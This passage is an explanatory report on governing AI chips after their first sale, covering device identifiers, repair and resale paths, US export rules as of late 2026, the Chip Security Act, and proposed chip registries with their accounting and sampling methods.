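# Governing AI accelerators through resale, repair, refurbishment and decommissioning

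## How AI accelerators are identified and what happens to them after the first sale

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer graphics. The H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, is the usual point of comparison. Compute governance means governing AI by regulating or monitoring this hardware. Its most developed form is export restrictions, which bar certain buyers from getting the fastest chips. Researchers have proposed going further by registering every advanced chip and adding circuits that would prove a chip's identity or location.

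Hardware is a practical place to start governing AI because the other ingredients, such as trained models and algorithms, are easy to copy and send over a network. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that set chips apart. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so governments can deny people access to them. Their computing power is easy to measure. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of their production, including design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the number of plants making chips below 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen in 2023. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington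 think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that only a handful of countries would have to agree to put security features into every leading AI chip.

Accelerators are expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's tracked AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

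AI chips can be counted, but the available totals are estimates. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same computing speed. That figure comes from company revenue, disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two, and it does not explicitly subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners informally, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and puts a significant minority of computing power under "Other". These estimates of what makers shipped cannot show where a particular chip is now, and some of the more ambitious plans depend on knowing that. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements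 About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify what those chips were doing.

### The layers of the product and their identifiers

A product sold as an "H100" is several objects, one inside another. The die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, shares a package with stacks of fast memory. The package, its power supply and its connectors sit on a circuit board to form a module, which is the unit people usually sell and repair. Some modules are cards that plug into an ordinary server slot. Others bolt onto a baseboard, a larger circuit board that holds eight modules in a typical H100 server. The server adds ordinary processors, storage and network connections.

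In newer products, the rack has become a unit of its own. NVIDIA's (2025) user guide to the DGX GB200 system describes a rack of 72 GPUs that draws about 120 kilowatts. The rack has 18 compute trays, each holding four GPUs and two ordinary processors, and nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs.

Each layer has its own identifiers. The most visible is the printed label. According to NVIDIA's (2023) guide to finding a GPU's serial number, every model has a sticker with the number and a bar code. Software can also read the serial number. In its manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool for managing its GPUs, NVIDIA defines the serial number as a unique and unchangeable value that matches the one on the board. Because the number identifies the board, several GPUs on the same board may share it.

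NVIDIA provides a universally unique identifier (UUID) and a 64-bit per-device identifier for the GPU itself. The UUID is not printed on any label, so a warehouse worker cannot check it with a bar-code reader. Checking it requires installing the GPU in a working machine and querying it. NVIDIA's definitions of the two identifiers do not specify which component stores them, so it is unclear from them whether the identifiers would stay with the processor or the original board if a repairer moved the processor to a different board.

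Besides these numbers, an accelerator has a cryptographic key, a secret that lets it prove which device it is. Ansari reports that the manufacturer fuses such keys into the H100 GPU itself. Other designs put the key next to the processor. In the accelerator described in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), a separate microcontroller generates a Card Identity Key, which identifies the card and would stay with it if the processor were removed. The key's location can vary even within a single product. In the switch system of its GB200 racks, NVIDIA keeps identity keys inside some chips, in a companion security chip for others, and elsewhere in a trusted platform module, a standard security component.

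The last group of identifiers gives a GPU's location. NVIDIA's software can report the serial number of the chassis around a GPU, its slot, its tray and its module ID. In the eight-GPU server covered by Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module*, the GPU in the first socket has module ID 1, whichever GPU that is. A server's serial number can similarly remain in use after the part that stored it is replaced. Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* requires technicians who replace a system board to re-enter the machine's serial number, so the number stays with the machine as its owner's records describe it.

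| Layer | Identifier | After someone breaks up the server |
|---|---|---|
| Rack and chassis | Chassis serial number, slot, tray, module ID | Stays behind; describes a position |
| Server | Serial number in the system board's firmware | Stays behind |
| Baseboard | Its own serial and part numbers | Stays with the baseboard, not with a module taken off it |
| Module or card | Printed serial number, also readable by software | Goes with the module |
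| GPU | UUID and per-device identifier | Goes with the module; the definitions do not settle what happens if die and board part |
| Die | Key fused into the silicon, in designs that have one | Goes with the die |

Someone who buys a single H100 module from a dismantled server receives the module's label, UUID and fused key, but none of the numbers that tied it to that server.

### Registry, attestation and know-your-customer rules

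A chip registry is a record of which chips exist, with at least an identifier, a holder and a location for each. Ansari describes one that tracks every state-of-the-art chip by a unique identifier from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as states account for nuclear material. Someone has to report each event that changes an entry, such as a sale, a move, a loss or a shredding.

Attestation is a statement by a device about its identity or state, signed with the device's private key. To verify it, the checker follows a chain of certificates from that key back to the manufacturer. The statement may also contain measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the device's firmware and settings that the checker can compare with the manufacturer's reference values. When the checker is somewhere else, this is called remote attestation. It can support location verification, which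 is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, because a distant server must first establish which chip is answering.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, modelled on those in banking, require a seller to establish who the buyer is and what the goods are for. In AI, they can apply to chip sellers and to cloud providers, which rent out computing power over a network. Ansari lists three things to verify about a cloud customer: the people who ultimately own it, its key personnel and its stated purpose. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the US Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when a later order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

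### One server from first owner to shredder

A cloud company can buy a new server with eight H100 modules without ever having dealt with NVIDIA. Epoch AI notes that chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customers, which can be the firms that assemble servers. The first sale of the module and the first sale of the server are then separate transactions with different buyers. If the cloud company signs up for NVIDIA's support, however, this creates a record linking its account to the product and, where applicable, to a serial number.

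Some years later the company sells the server through a broker, a dealer in used equipment. NVIDIA's support entitlements are non-transferable and may end when the product passes to another party. A commercial record that connected a serial number with a holder can therefore stop at the first resale, even if nobody intends to hide anything. The broker can also break up the server. Lenovo treats a GPU and its heat sink as one replaceable part and, in *Install the H100/H200 GPU complex*, the populated baseboard as another. The work requires trained technicians, and removing a single module also requires lifting equipment, so this is a job for a workshop or a data centre.

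When a module fails, manufacturers take back faulty parts under a return merchandise authorisation (RMA). NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) calls for diagnostic logs from the customer and evidence that the fault lies in the GPU. It recommends testing a known good board in the same server and, if possible, the suspect board in another server. Ordinary fault-finding thus moves accelerators between machines, and a control that tracks only sales would miss these moves.

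Some faults never lead to a return. For Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* allows a GPU with repeated errors in one memory bank to switch to a spare memory channel, if it has one, and return to service. On certain GPUs from the preceding Hopper generation, which includes the H100, diagnostics run before a return can permanently deactivate a faulty channel by programming fuses in the hardware. This changes the measurements in the GPU's attestation. NVIDIA warned customers that older drivers would report attestation failures on GPUs repaired this way with its approval, and that these failures did not indicate a security breach. An inspector who treated every failed attestation as tampering would have wrongly accused the owners of these GPUs.

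If the module is returned, its replacement goes in the same socket and takes the same module ID. An inventory by position therefore shows eight GPUs both before and after the swap, although the serial number, UUID and key in that socket are new. Support staff identify the part itself. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* accepts the UUID but recommends the serial number because it is easier to search for. How much repair owners may do themselves depends on the product. For the GB200 rack, NVIDIA lists only power supply modules, the power supplies' management module and cache drives as customer-replaceable, and it tells customers to use only NVIDIA replacement parts. A second owner whose support has lapsed may have to look for a used module or an independent repairer.

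Refurbishment means testing, repairing and reselling used equipment as working goods. A refurbisher can build complete servers from several incomplete ones, so one machine may contain modules that had different first owners. Some repairs involve board rework, which means replacing or moving components on a circuit board, including the main processor. Afterward, the sticker on the board and the die beneath the heat sink may come from different original units.

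Finally, the owner decommissions the server, often through a company in IT asset disposition (ITAD), the trade that collects, wipes, resells or recycles retired computing equipment. Working modules can return to the market. A salvager may take usable components off dead boards, and the rest goes to a recycler or a shredder. Shredding destroys the label, the stored numbers and the key, so afterwards only paperwork can establish that a particular chip is gone. A missing attestation can't establish this, because a working chip stored in a crate doesn't send one either.

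### Four questions for each stage

A control designed around the first sale starts with a known chip and a known buyer. How well it works later in the chip's life depends on the answers to four questions.

Accelerator identifiers differ in how long they stay with the computing part. A module ID no longer follows that part once a technician removes the module. A printed serial number stays with it through any number of resales, as long as the board and die remain together, and a key fused into the die stays with it even after rework. A registry built on serial numbers and an attestation system built on fused keys could therefore have conflicting records of the same refurbished module.

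Controlling AI accelerators after the first sale requires someone with a legal duty to check the buyer, report the move or refuse the sale. US export law still covers reexports, which move a chip from one foreign country to another, and certain in-country transfers, which change its end user or end use within the same foreign country. Whether a particular broker, repair shop or recycler has a duty under those rules depends on the chip, the place and the customer.

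A missing chip will be noticed only if somebody expects it to be there and records its absence, whether through a stocktake, a missed attestation or a registry entry that nobody renews. National and global totals are too imprecise to reveal such losses. If one per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents went missing, the gap of 150,000 would be too small to detect in estimates that are uncertain by a factor of two.

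A few thousand working salvaged modules may matter a great deal to a government worried about the largest AI systems, though a single one matters little. Their age matters too, and how long accelerators last is disputed. Epoch AI notes that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. Old chips are therefore a shrinking share of the total, but a buyer shut out by export rules needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply they represent. Large-scale training often requires thousands of chips, and 150,000 H100-equivalents is far above that.

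## What export law asks of later buyers, sellers and repairers

Whether a broker or a repair shop has any duty under export law depends mostly on the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even when the chip, the seller and the buyer are all outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations. It first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The regulations continue to apply when a chip is moved or resold, so an H100 in a Jakarta warehouse is still subject to them after three changes of owner, and anyone who handles it there can violate them.

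### The events that create a duty

A licence can be necessary for an export, which is a shipment out of the United States, as well as for a reexport or an in-country transfer. None of the three requires a sale. A company that moves its own servers from Japan to Thailand has reexported them, and a company that puts its chips to a new use may have transferred them without moving them. A sale between two firms in the United States is none of the three, so it needs no licence.

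Whether an event requires a licence depends first on the item's classification number under the EAR. The number is 3A090 for the fastest chips, 4A090 for computers and circuit assemblies that contain them, and one ending in ".z" for similar products that also fall under another entry, such as the one for encryption. Modules removed from a server remain controlled because each still contains a controlled chip.

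On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the company itself operates. A dealer in Frankfurt who sells used H100s to another Frankfurt firm therefore has to check where that firm and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

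Many duties depend on "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts. Under the regulations' know-your-customer guidance, sellers should look into red flags, such as a buyer who is evasive about the end use or whose business does not fit the product. Without a red flag or an express requirement, sellers need not inquire into or verify the customer's statements.

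General Prohibition Ten of the EAR applies even to people who never export anything. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, store, use, dispose of or service an item with knowledge that a violation of the regulations has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A broker in Texas who sells modules knowing that the customer will smuggle them abroad breaks this rule, and so does a technician who repairs a board knowing that someone smuggled it. But the rule does not require either of them to trace a board's history when nothing looks wrong.

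### The November 2026 rule

Later holders of advanced chips have had more to check since 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule added a licence requirement for sending these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. The Bureau chose them because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting duties.

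That exclusion depends on which company receives the chip. If an American cloud company receives servers in Malaysia without needing a licence and later sells them to a Malaysian firm, the resale needs a licence because the buyer does not qualify for the exclusion.

In July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. A used accelerator going from Penang to Bangkok therefore needs both a Malaysian permit and a US reexport licence, unless an exclusion applies. Because the Malaysian permit applies at the border, a sale from one Malaysian company to another does not need one.

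The other main change, § 744.24, concerns data centres that rent computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. The new section regulates the chips rather than the rentals. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to such companies.

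The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the US export rules' measure of computing power. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros:

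1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight GPUs each. It would take about 990 of the slower plug-in H100 cards, which rate about 12,100 TPP each, or just over four full racks of the newer GB200 system, which rates roughly 40,000 TPP per GPU.

The count covers the computing power available to the restricted customers at one site or across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work over a network. A small order of used equipment can therefore still need a licence. Sixteen modules amount to about 253,000 TPP, far below the threshold, but the seller needs a licence if it knows they are going into a data centre that already provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese tenant.

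The section also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and then gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, it has changed the chips' end use. A change of end use within a country counts as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer to get a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this requirement applies whether or not the present holder took part in the original transaction.

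Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The EAR normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but under § 744.24 this exemption is unavailable when the supplier knows of a prohibited end use. A refurbisher that builds servers abroad from a local chassis and salvaged H100 modules could not then claim the exemption, even if the modules were only a small share of the server's content.

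According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau made "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If some of those deployments were unlawful, General Prohibition Ten would apply to anyone who knowingly buys or services their hardware. A careful buyer of retired servers would then want to know who rented them from the first owner.

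### Licensed sales to China

Since January 2026, some chips have had a legal route to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain license applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 is below both limits.

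For the first transaction, the applicant must certify that the export will not delay American orders and that the computing power of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the performance of each shipment before it leaves, but may test only a sample. The applicant must also describe the physical security at the receiving site, rule out military users and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

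The KYC condition concerns renters rather than later buyers. It requires the applicant to obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's procedures for keeping prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and to submit it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. No separate clause in the policy deals with resale. Resale is still limited because case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, while reexports to China and transfers within it remain under a presumption of denial.

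Oddly, the rules therefore treat exports of new chips more favourably than resales of used ones. An American exporter can apply to ship a new H200 to Shanghai and have the application considered on its merits. A dealer in Dubai who wants to send a used one to the same customer should expect a refusal, as should the Shanghai customer if it later tries to sell the chip to another local buyer. Resale still formally requires a licence, but the Bureau can't use the laboratory test to detect unlicensed resales, because the test measures performance and takes place before the chip is exported. The licensed route may matter little for now, since Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

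### Repairs, spare parts and returned units

Export law treats a repair abroad as a series of shipments. A data centre in Bangkok needs no US export licence to send a faulty module to a depot in the United States, because the module is entering the country. Sending it to a depot in Taiwan is a reexport. Sending back a replacement is an export from the United States or a reexport from Taiwan, and Thailand has been on the licence list since November.

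The EAR contain a licence exception, RPL (§ 740.10), that allows a supplier to replace a defective part one for one without a licence. The equipment under repair must have reached its owner lawfully, the new part may not improve its performance, and the old part must be returned to the supplier or destroyed. A circuit board with its components mounted can count as a part. The exception does not cover stocking spare equipment abroad for future use or replacing equipment that has worn out through normal use. For companies with a D:5 parent, Bureau of Industry and Security guidance refers exporters to a short list of exceptions that remain open for advanced chips, and RPL has been on that list since 2022.

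A manufacturer's own returns programme can meet these terms easily, because the manufacturer knows about the original sale, sends an equivalent module and gets the faulty one back. An independent supplier of used modules will find it harder to establish that the original export was lawful, since the third owner of a server may have no papers that show it. The condition on the old part also limits salvage, because the owner can't keep a failed board for its components or sell it to someone who might repair it. That condition is one of the few parts of export law that cover a chip's removal from service, although the supplier keeps the records and the Bureau sees them only if it asks.

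End-use controls such as § 744.24 also limit RPL, because they generally rule out any licence exception they don't name. RPL may therefore not cover a spare part for a data centre with large Chinese tenants, even if a right-to-repair law entitles the owner to that part.

A technician who repairs a module and returns it to its owner in the same country ordinarily makes no transfer, because neither the end user nor the end use has changed. General Prohibition Ten still applies if the technician knows that the chip arrived illegally. The May guidance gave some relief to "bona fide" data centre operators, who need not cease "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" because of it until the Bureau of Industry and Security gives further notice. The Bureau addressed that relief to operators and did not mention outside repairers or recyclers.

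### The Chip Security Act

All these duties depend on somebody asking the right question at the time of a transfer. The *Chip Security Act*, a bill before Congress, would add a check on the chip after it arrives. The version Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 would require every covered chip to have location verification before it goes abroad. In June 2026 he offered a revised text for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which would give the Commerce Department more time and more choice.

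| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What a chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for licence holders with credible information | Optional: Commerce may require them when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not diverted |
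| Who must supply data for a record of chips | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to alter how they function | No instruction to require kill switches or geofencing |

The June text covers chips and computers classified under 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" numbers, along with close equivalents, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It lists three permitted mechanisms and allows others. The three include periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination, and location checking, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was technically feasible, according to a *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom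 America.

Under the remaining named mechanism, an American company, or another company that Commerce trusts, periodically states that all its chips are accounted for. To qualify, an American company must certify that it continuously and securely controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal, and it must carry out or directly supervise the repairs the statement covers. An operator that sends modules to an independent workshop could therefore lose this option and have to use another mechanism.

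Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 to propose regulations and a year to finish them. Annual reviews would begin by the second anniversary of enactment, and stronger mechanisms could follow up to two years after a review. The wording of the central duty has also loosened. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce had to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires this "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself submits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the audits are only periodic and argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice to be reliable.

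The most important provision for used chips applies the requirement to reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports. A dealer in São Paulo who resold ten-year-old accelerators would have to supply them with a working mechanism, just as NVIDIA would for new ones. The June text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, so older chips could comply through software or audits. It also allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before a report is due, which would help owners of GPUs whose attestations fail after an approved repair. But the text does not list repairers or recyclers among those who must supply data, and it does not direct Commerce to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States.

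As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report carried by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one negotiators needed to attach three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, and that they expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass that text, and the president would have to sign it. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the flexible June text better than the original bill.

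In May 2025 Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, announced plans for a bill that would go further. It would have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence. The licence requirement would affect second-hand buyers more than any sales rule, because a chip would be useless to a buyer who lacked a licence. It would also make honest owners dependent on the issuer for as long as the hardware ran. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to impose such a requirement.

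### One server through four sales

The duties are easiest to compare by following one example server through four sales under the rules in force in December 2026. The server has eight H100s, about 127,000 TPP in all. Two of the companies in the example are Malaysian, and neither has an American parent.

| Sale | Event in US law | What the seller must establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assembler in California to cloud company in Texas | None | Nothing, unless it knows of a planned violation |
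| 2. Cloud company to broker in Texas | None | Nothing, unless it knows of a planned violation |
| 3. Broker to refurbisher in Malaysia | Export | Classification, end user, end use and ultimate parent; needs a licence |
| 4. Refurbisher to data centre operator in Malaysia | In-country transfer | The same, including whom the data centre serves; needs a licence |

Only the companies' own books record the first two sales. The cloud company does not have to ask the broker where the server will go, and neither has to tell the Bureau that it changed hands. If the server were then resold through a chain of ten more American firms, none of those sales would require a licence or a report.

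At the third sale, the broker has the duties of an exporter. It must classify the server, screen the buyer against the US lists of restricted parties, identify the buyer's ultimate parent and ask how the server will be used. A refurbisher that buys for stock may not yet have an end user to name, which makes a licence harder to get.

The refurbisher then needs its own US licence for the fourth sale, even though it is a foreign company selling to a foreign customer. It should ask whether the data centre has tenants from embargoed countries and how much computing power they use. If the operator takes on such a tenant a year later and passes the 12,000,000 threshold, the duty falls on the operator, which may never have dealt with an American company.

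If the refurbisher had sold to a German company instead, it would have needed a Malaysian permit but no US licence based on the destination. It would still have had to rule out a Chinese parent company and a data centre covered by § 744.24. The same US rules would apply to every later sale inside Germany.

### How far sellers' checks can carry the system

There is a good case for relying on sellers, because they meet the customer, see the delivery address and know what a normal order looks like, while the Bureau of Industry and Security may never hear of the deal. The Bureau's November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. This duty applies again at each sale abroad, so a dealer can catch a buyer whom nobody had reason to examine when the chip was new. The Bureau is also considering import restrictions and new licence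 requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

Large vendors can add private duties to the legal ones. According to Faisal, NVIDIA announced on 30 November that foreign customers specialising in AI cloud services will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips so that the US government can audit them. This condition binds NVIDIA's customer, but whether it also binds someone who buys the customer's old servers depends on the resale contract.

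One argument against relying on export law to govern resale is that later sellers may know less about their buyers than the first exporter does. The first exporter deals with a large company about a large order. The fourth may be a small refurbisher relying on a form the buyer filled in, which the law allows it to accept if there are no red flags. Businesses must keep export records for five years, but an accelerator can last longer. Sales within the United States also break the chain of export records, so a company that exports a server after several domestic sales may have no idea where it has been.

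An improper buyer can also try several dealers. If each dealer in used accelerators independently turned away such buyers nine times out of ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, a buyer who approached ten dealers would still have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding one who would sell. New flagship systems, by contrast, come from a few manufacturers and their partners, who can share warnings. As chips spread more widely through the second-hand trade, an improper buyer's success depends more on the least careful dealer.

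Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the quantity bought. A seller asked to supply 758 H100s in one delivery has good reason to ask about the building, the power supply and the tenants. Buying the same number in lots of eight takes 95 purchases, and no seller has to learn about the other 94.

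## Registry proposals: recording transfer, loss and destruction

A registry could record those 95 purchases in one place if every seller reported its sale. Researchers have proposed several such registries since 2023, some to catch smugglers and others to police a treaty on AI. The evidence for them consists of reasoning about their designs. Nobody has yet observed an AI chip registry over the full life of the hardware, so claims about how one would work when chips are resold, broken or scrapped are predictions.

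### What the designs record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme, which requires a chip registry, for checking that nobody has trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine the snapshots on a random sample of chips. To draw that sample, they would need a directory of who owns each chip, updated whenever a chip was transferred or damaged. Inspectors would also check a chip's serial number to confirm that its owner had not secretly resold it.

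CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security pilot a registry of exported chips. Every two weeks the Bureau would pick chips at random, and their owners would have to post them at short notice to one of about 30 US trade offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, the Bureau could investigate its previous owners as well as the current one, which would give anyone selling a used chip a reason to report the sale.

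Later designs are meant to support international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centre operators register their chips and their locations, and that each sale include updating the entry with the new owner. Inspectors would look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras could watch the rest between visits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory. A central database would then log its owners, its declared use and every transfer between organisations or across borders.

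The strictest rules are in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites. Each country would give the coalition's technical body a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

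The most recent survey of such ideas is Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware-level mechanisms, published in April 2026. It rates a registry as "near-term", meaning that building one would take engineering effort but no fundamental research.

All these designs would follow a chip to its next owner. They differ more over what happens when the chip stops working.

| Design | Change of owner | Breakage | Loss or destruction |
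|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Update to the directory | Update to the directory | Investigation if one owner loses a large number |
| CNAS | Report to the registry | No separate rule | Report to the registry |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Entry in the central database | No rule | No rule |
| Scher and colleagues | 14 days' notice and prior approval | Chip still counts as working | Chip still counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction |
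| Ansari | Registry follows the chip | No rule | Registry runs until destruction, with no procedure for recording it |

The draft treaty would bar owners from destroying chips without oversight, and bar anyone from salvaging or reselling parts from broken or surplus chips without express permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in an unmonitored site. The other designs don't address this possibility, though a refurbisher can sometimes return a failed module to service. The treaty would heavily burden the repair trade. A workshop would need permission to move a power component from a dead board to a repairable one. Read literally, the 14-day rule would also delay sending a failed module to a repair depot, because it covers "any planned transfer" of AI chips except in safety or security emergencies.

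The registry designs are not independent, so the general agreement that a registry is feasible is weaker support than it looks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the draft treaty share an author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from *Mechanisms to Verify*, and Ansari in turn cites their work.

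### The stock account

Any of these registries would have to balance like a warehouse's books:

opening stock + receipts − transfers out − chips destroyed = closing stock

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 9,500 chips, receives 1,200, sells 400 and destroys 300. It should end the year with 10,000. If inspectors count 9,900, then 100 chips are missing. But if the owner had reported 400 chips destroyed instead of 300, the register would also show 9,900, and inspectors would not notice the missing 100.

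Transfers are easier to check than destruction because both the old and new owners should record them. A registry can then flag any sale that has no matching purchase. When an owner reports that a chip was destroyed, there is no buyer to confirm it. The same problem arises when an owner sells a chip to someone in a country that does not take part in the registry.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps the same kind of accounts. Under its standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons, material leaves the account only once the agency determines that nobody could practicably recover or use it. If the agency relied on a state's word, the state could declare plutonium to be waste and keep it. The draft treaty's destruction certificate applies this rule to chips.

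In one respect chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Some uranium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so a nuclear plant's books rarely balance exactly. Chips come in whole numbers, and a chip account should balance to the last unit. But a missing chip is harder to find. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, AI chips look much like other computers from a distance and have no notable physical attributes that would give them away. This makes it more important to get the evidence when the owner writes the chip off, because there may be no later chance. (What counts as good evidence of destruction is a question for the recycling trade.)

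A registry would have to handle many write-offs. CNAS roughly estimates that 5% of A100s, the generation before the H100, fail each year in intensive use. The manufacturer's specification implies less than 1%, but CNAS multiplied that rate by about five because GPUs in an older supercomputer had failed at roughly five times their specified rate. In a stock of 1 million chips, 5% is 50,000 failures a year. CNAS designed its inspections to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips, but 10,000 false write-offs would raise the yearly total by only a fifth, which might be mistaken for an unusually high failure rate. The manufacturer takes back many failed chips, and its receipts can confirm those write-offs. For the rest, the registry would have only the owner's report unless it required other evidence.

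### What a random sample can find

Counting every chip is expensive, so most of the designs rely on checking a random sample against the register. With 10,000 registered chips and 100 missing, each draw has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is where it should be. The chance that 300 draws all do so is about 5%, which means that the sample finds at least one gap about 95% of the time. With only 10 missing, it finds one about 26% of the time:

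100 missing: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

10 missing: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Raising the second figure to 95% would take about 2,600 inspections, a quarter of the stock. Random sampling therefore detects large gaps well but small ones poorly, so it suits a government worried about large AI clusters better than one that wants to stop every stray module.

CNAS turns the formula round to ask how many inspections the Bureau would need:

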